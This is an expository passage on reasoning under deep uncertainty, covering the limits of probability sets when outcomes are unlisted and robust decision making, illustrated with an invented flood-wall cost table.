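Sets of probabilities share a problem with single probabilities, since both need a list of the things that might happen. In *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, the blogger The Violet Hour compares two people at a poker table. One knows the rules and the deck, and can usefully estimate the chances that an opponent has a certain hand. The other doesn't know the rules, what is in a deck, or even what a card game is. It would be silly for this person to assign probabilities and choose the action with the highest expected value instead of asking what everyone is doing.

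A set of probabilities wouldn't help the newcomer. Suppose they expect one player to win all the money on the table, so they list each player as a possible winner. However widely their probabilities vary, every function in the set gives zero to any outcome that isn't on the list. If two players then split the money, updating by Bayes' theorem won't correct the mistake, because it never raises a probability from zero.

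Adding "something else" to the list avoids the zeros, and a careful person should do it. But the newcomer can't work out the expected value of a bet if they don't know what "something else" would pay. And when the surprise comes, they can't tell from the probability they reserved for it how to divide their belief among the new possibilities it suggests.

One could say that asking about the rules has the highest expected value, since information is worth having. The Violet Hour allows for this, but points out that the newcomer doesn't decide by calculating. The comparison also suggests when to trust probabilities about the distant future. The Violet Hour's conditions are evidence that forecasters do well on near-term questions, an understanding of why they do, and reason to believe that distant events work similarly.

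People often have to act before they have a good list. Bradley gives the example of flood defences, which engineers must design before anyone knows how floods will change. In one approach, *robust decision making*, analysts set probabilities aside at first and compare how each option does across many scenarios. They look for an option that does acceptably in nearly all of them, study the scenarios in which it fails, and then try to improve it. The table gives invented figures for a town's total costs, including flood damage, in millions of dollars.

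| | Small rise in sea level | Medium rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 60 | 200 |
| High wall | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Low wall that can be raised later | 20 | 45 | 70 |

The low wall is cheapest if the sea barely rises, and the high wall is cheapest if it rises a lot. In each of the three scenarios, the wall that can be raised costs at most 20 million more than the cheapest option. Its expected cost is therefore at most 20 million above that of the best choice, whatever probabilities someone gives to the scenarios, so the town can decide without first agreeing on them.

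The method works best when such an option exists. If the town could choose only between the low wall and the high one, it would have to ask how likely a large rise is. Analysts also have to decide which scenarios to include and what counts as acceptable. When they leave out a scenario because it is too far-fetched, they are judging its probability, even if they don't write down a number.

The table also doesn't cover scenarios nobody thought of. If a river behind the town floods, none of the walls will keep the water out. But a town that built the wall that can be raised has spent less so far than one that built the high wall, so it has more money left for pumps.
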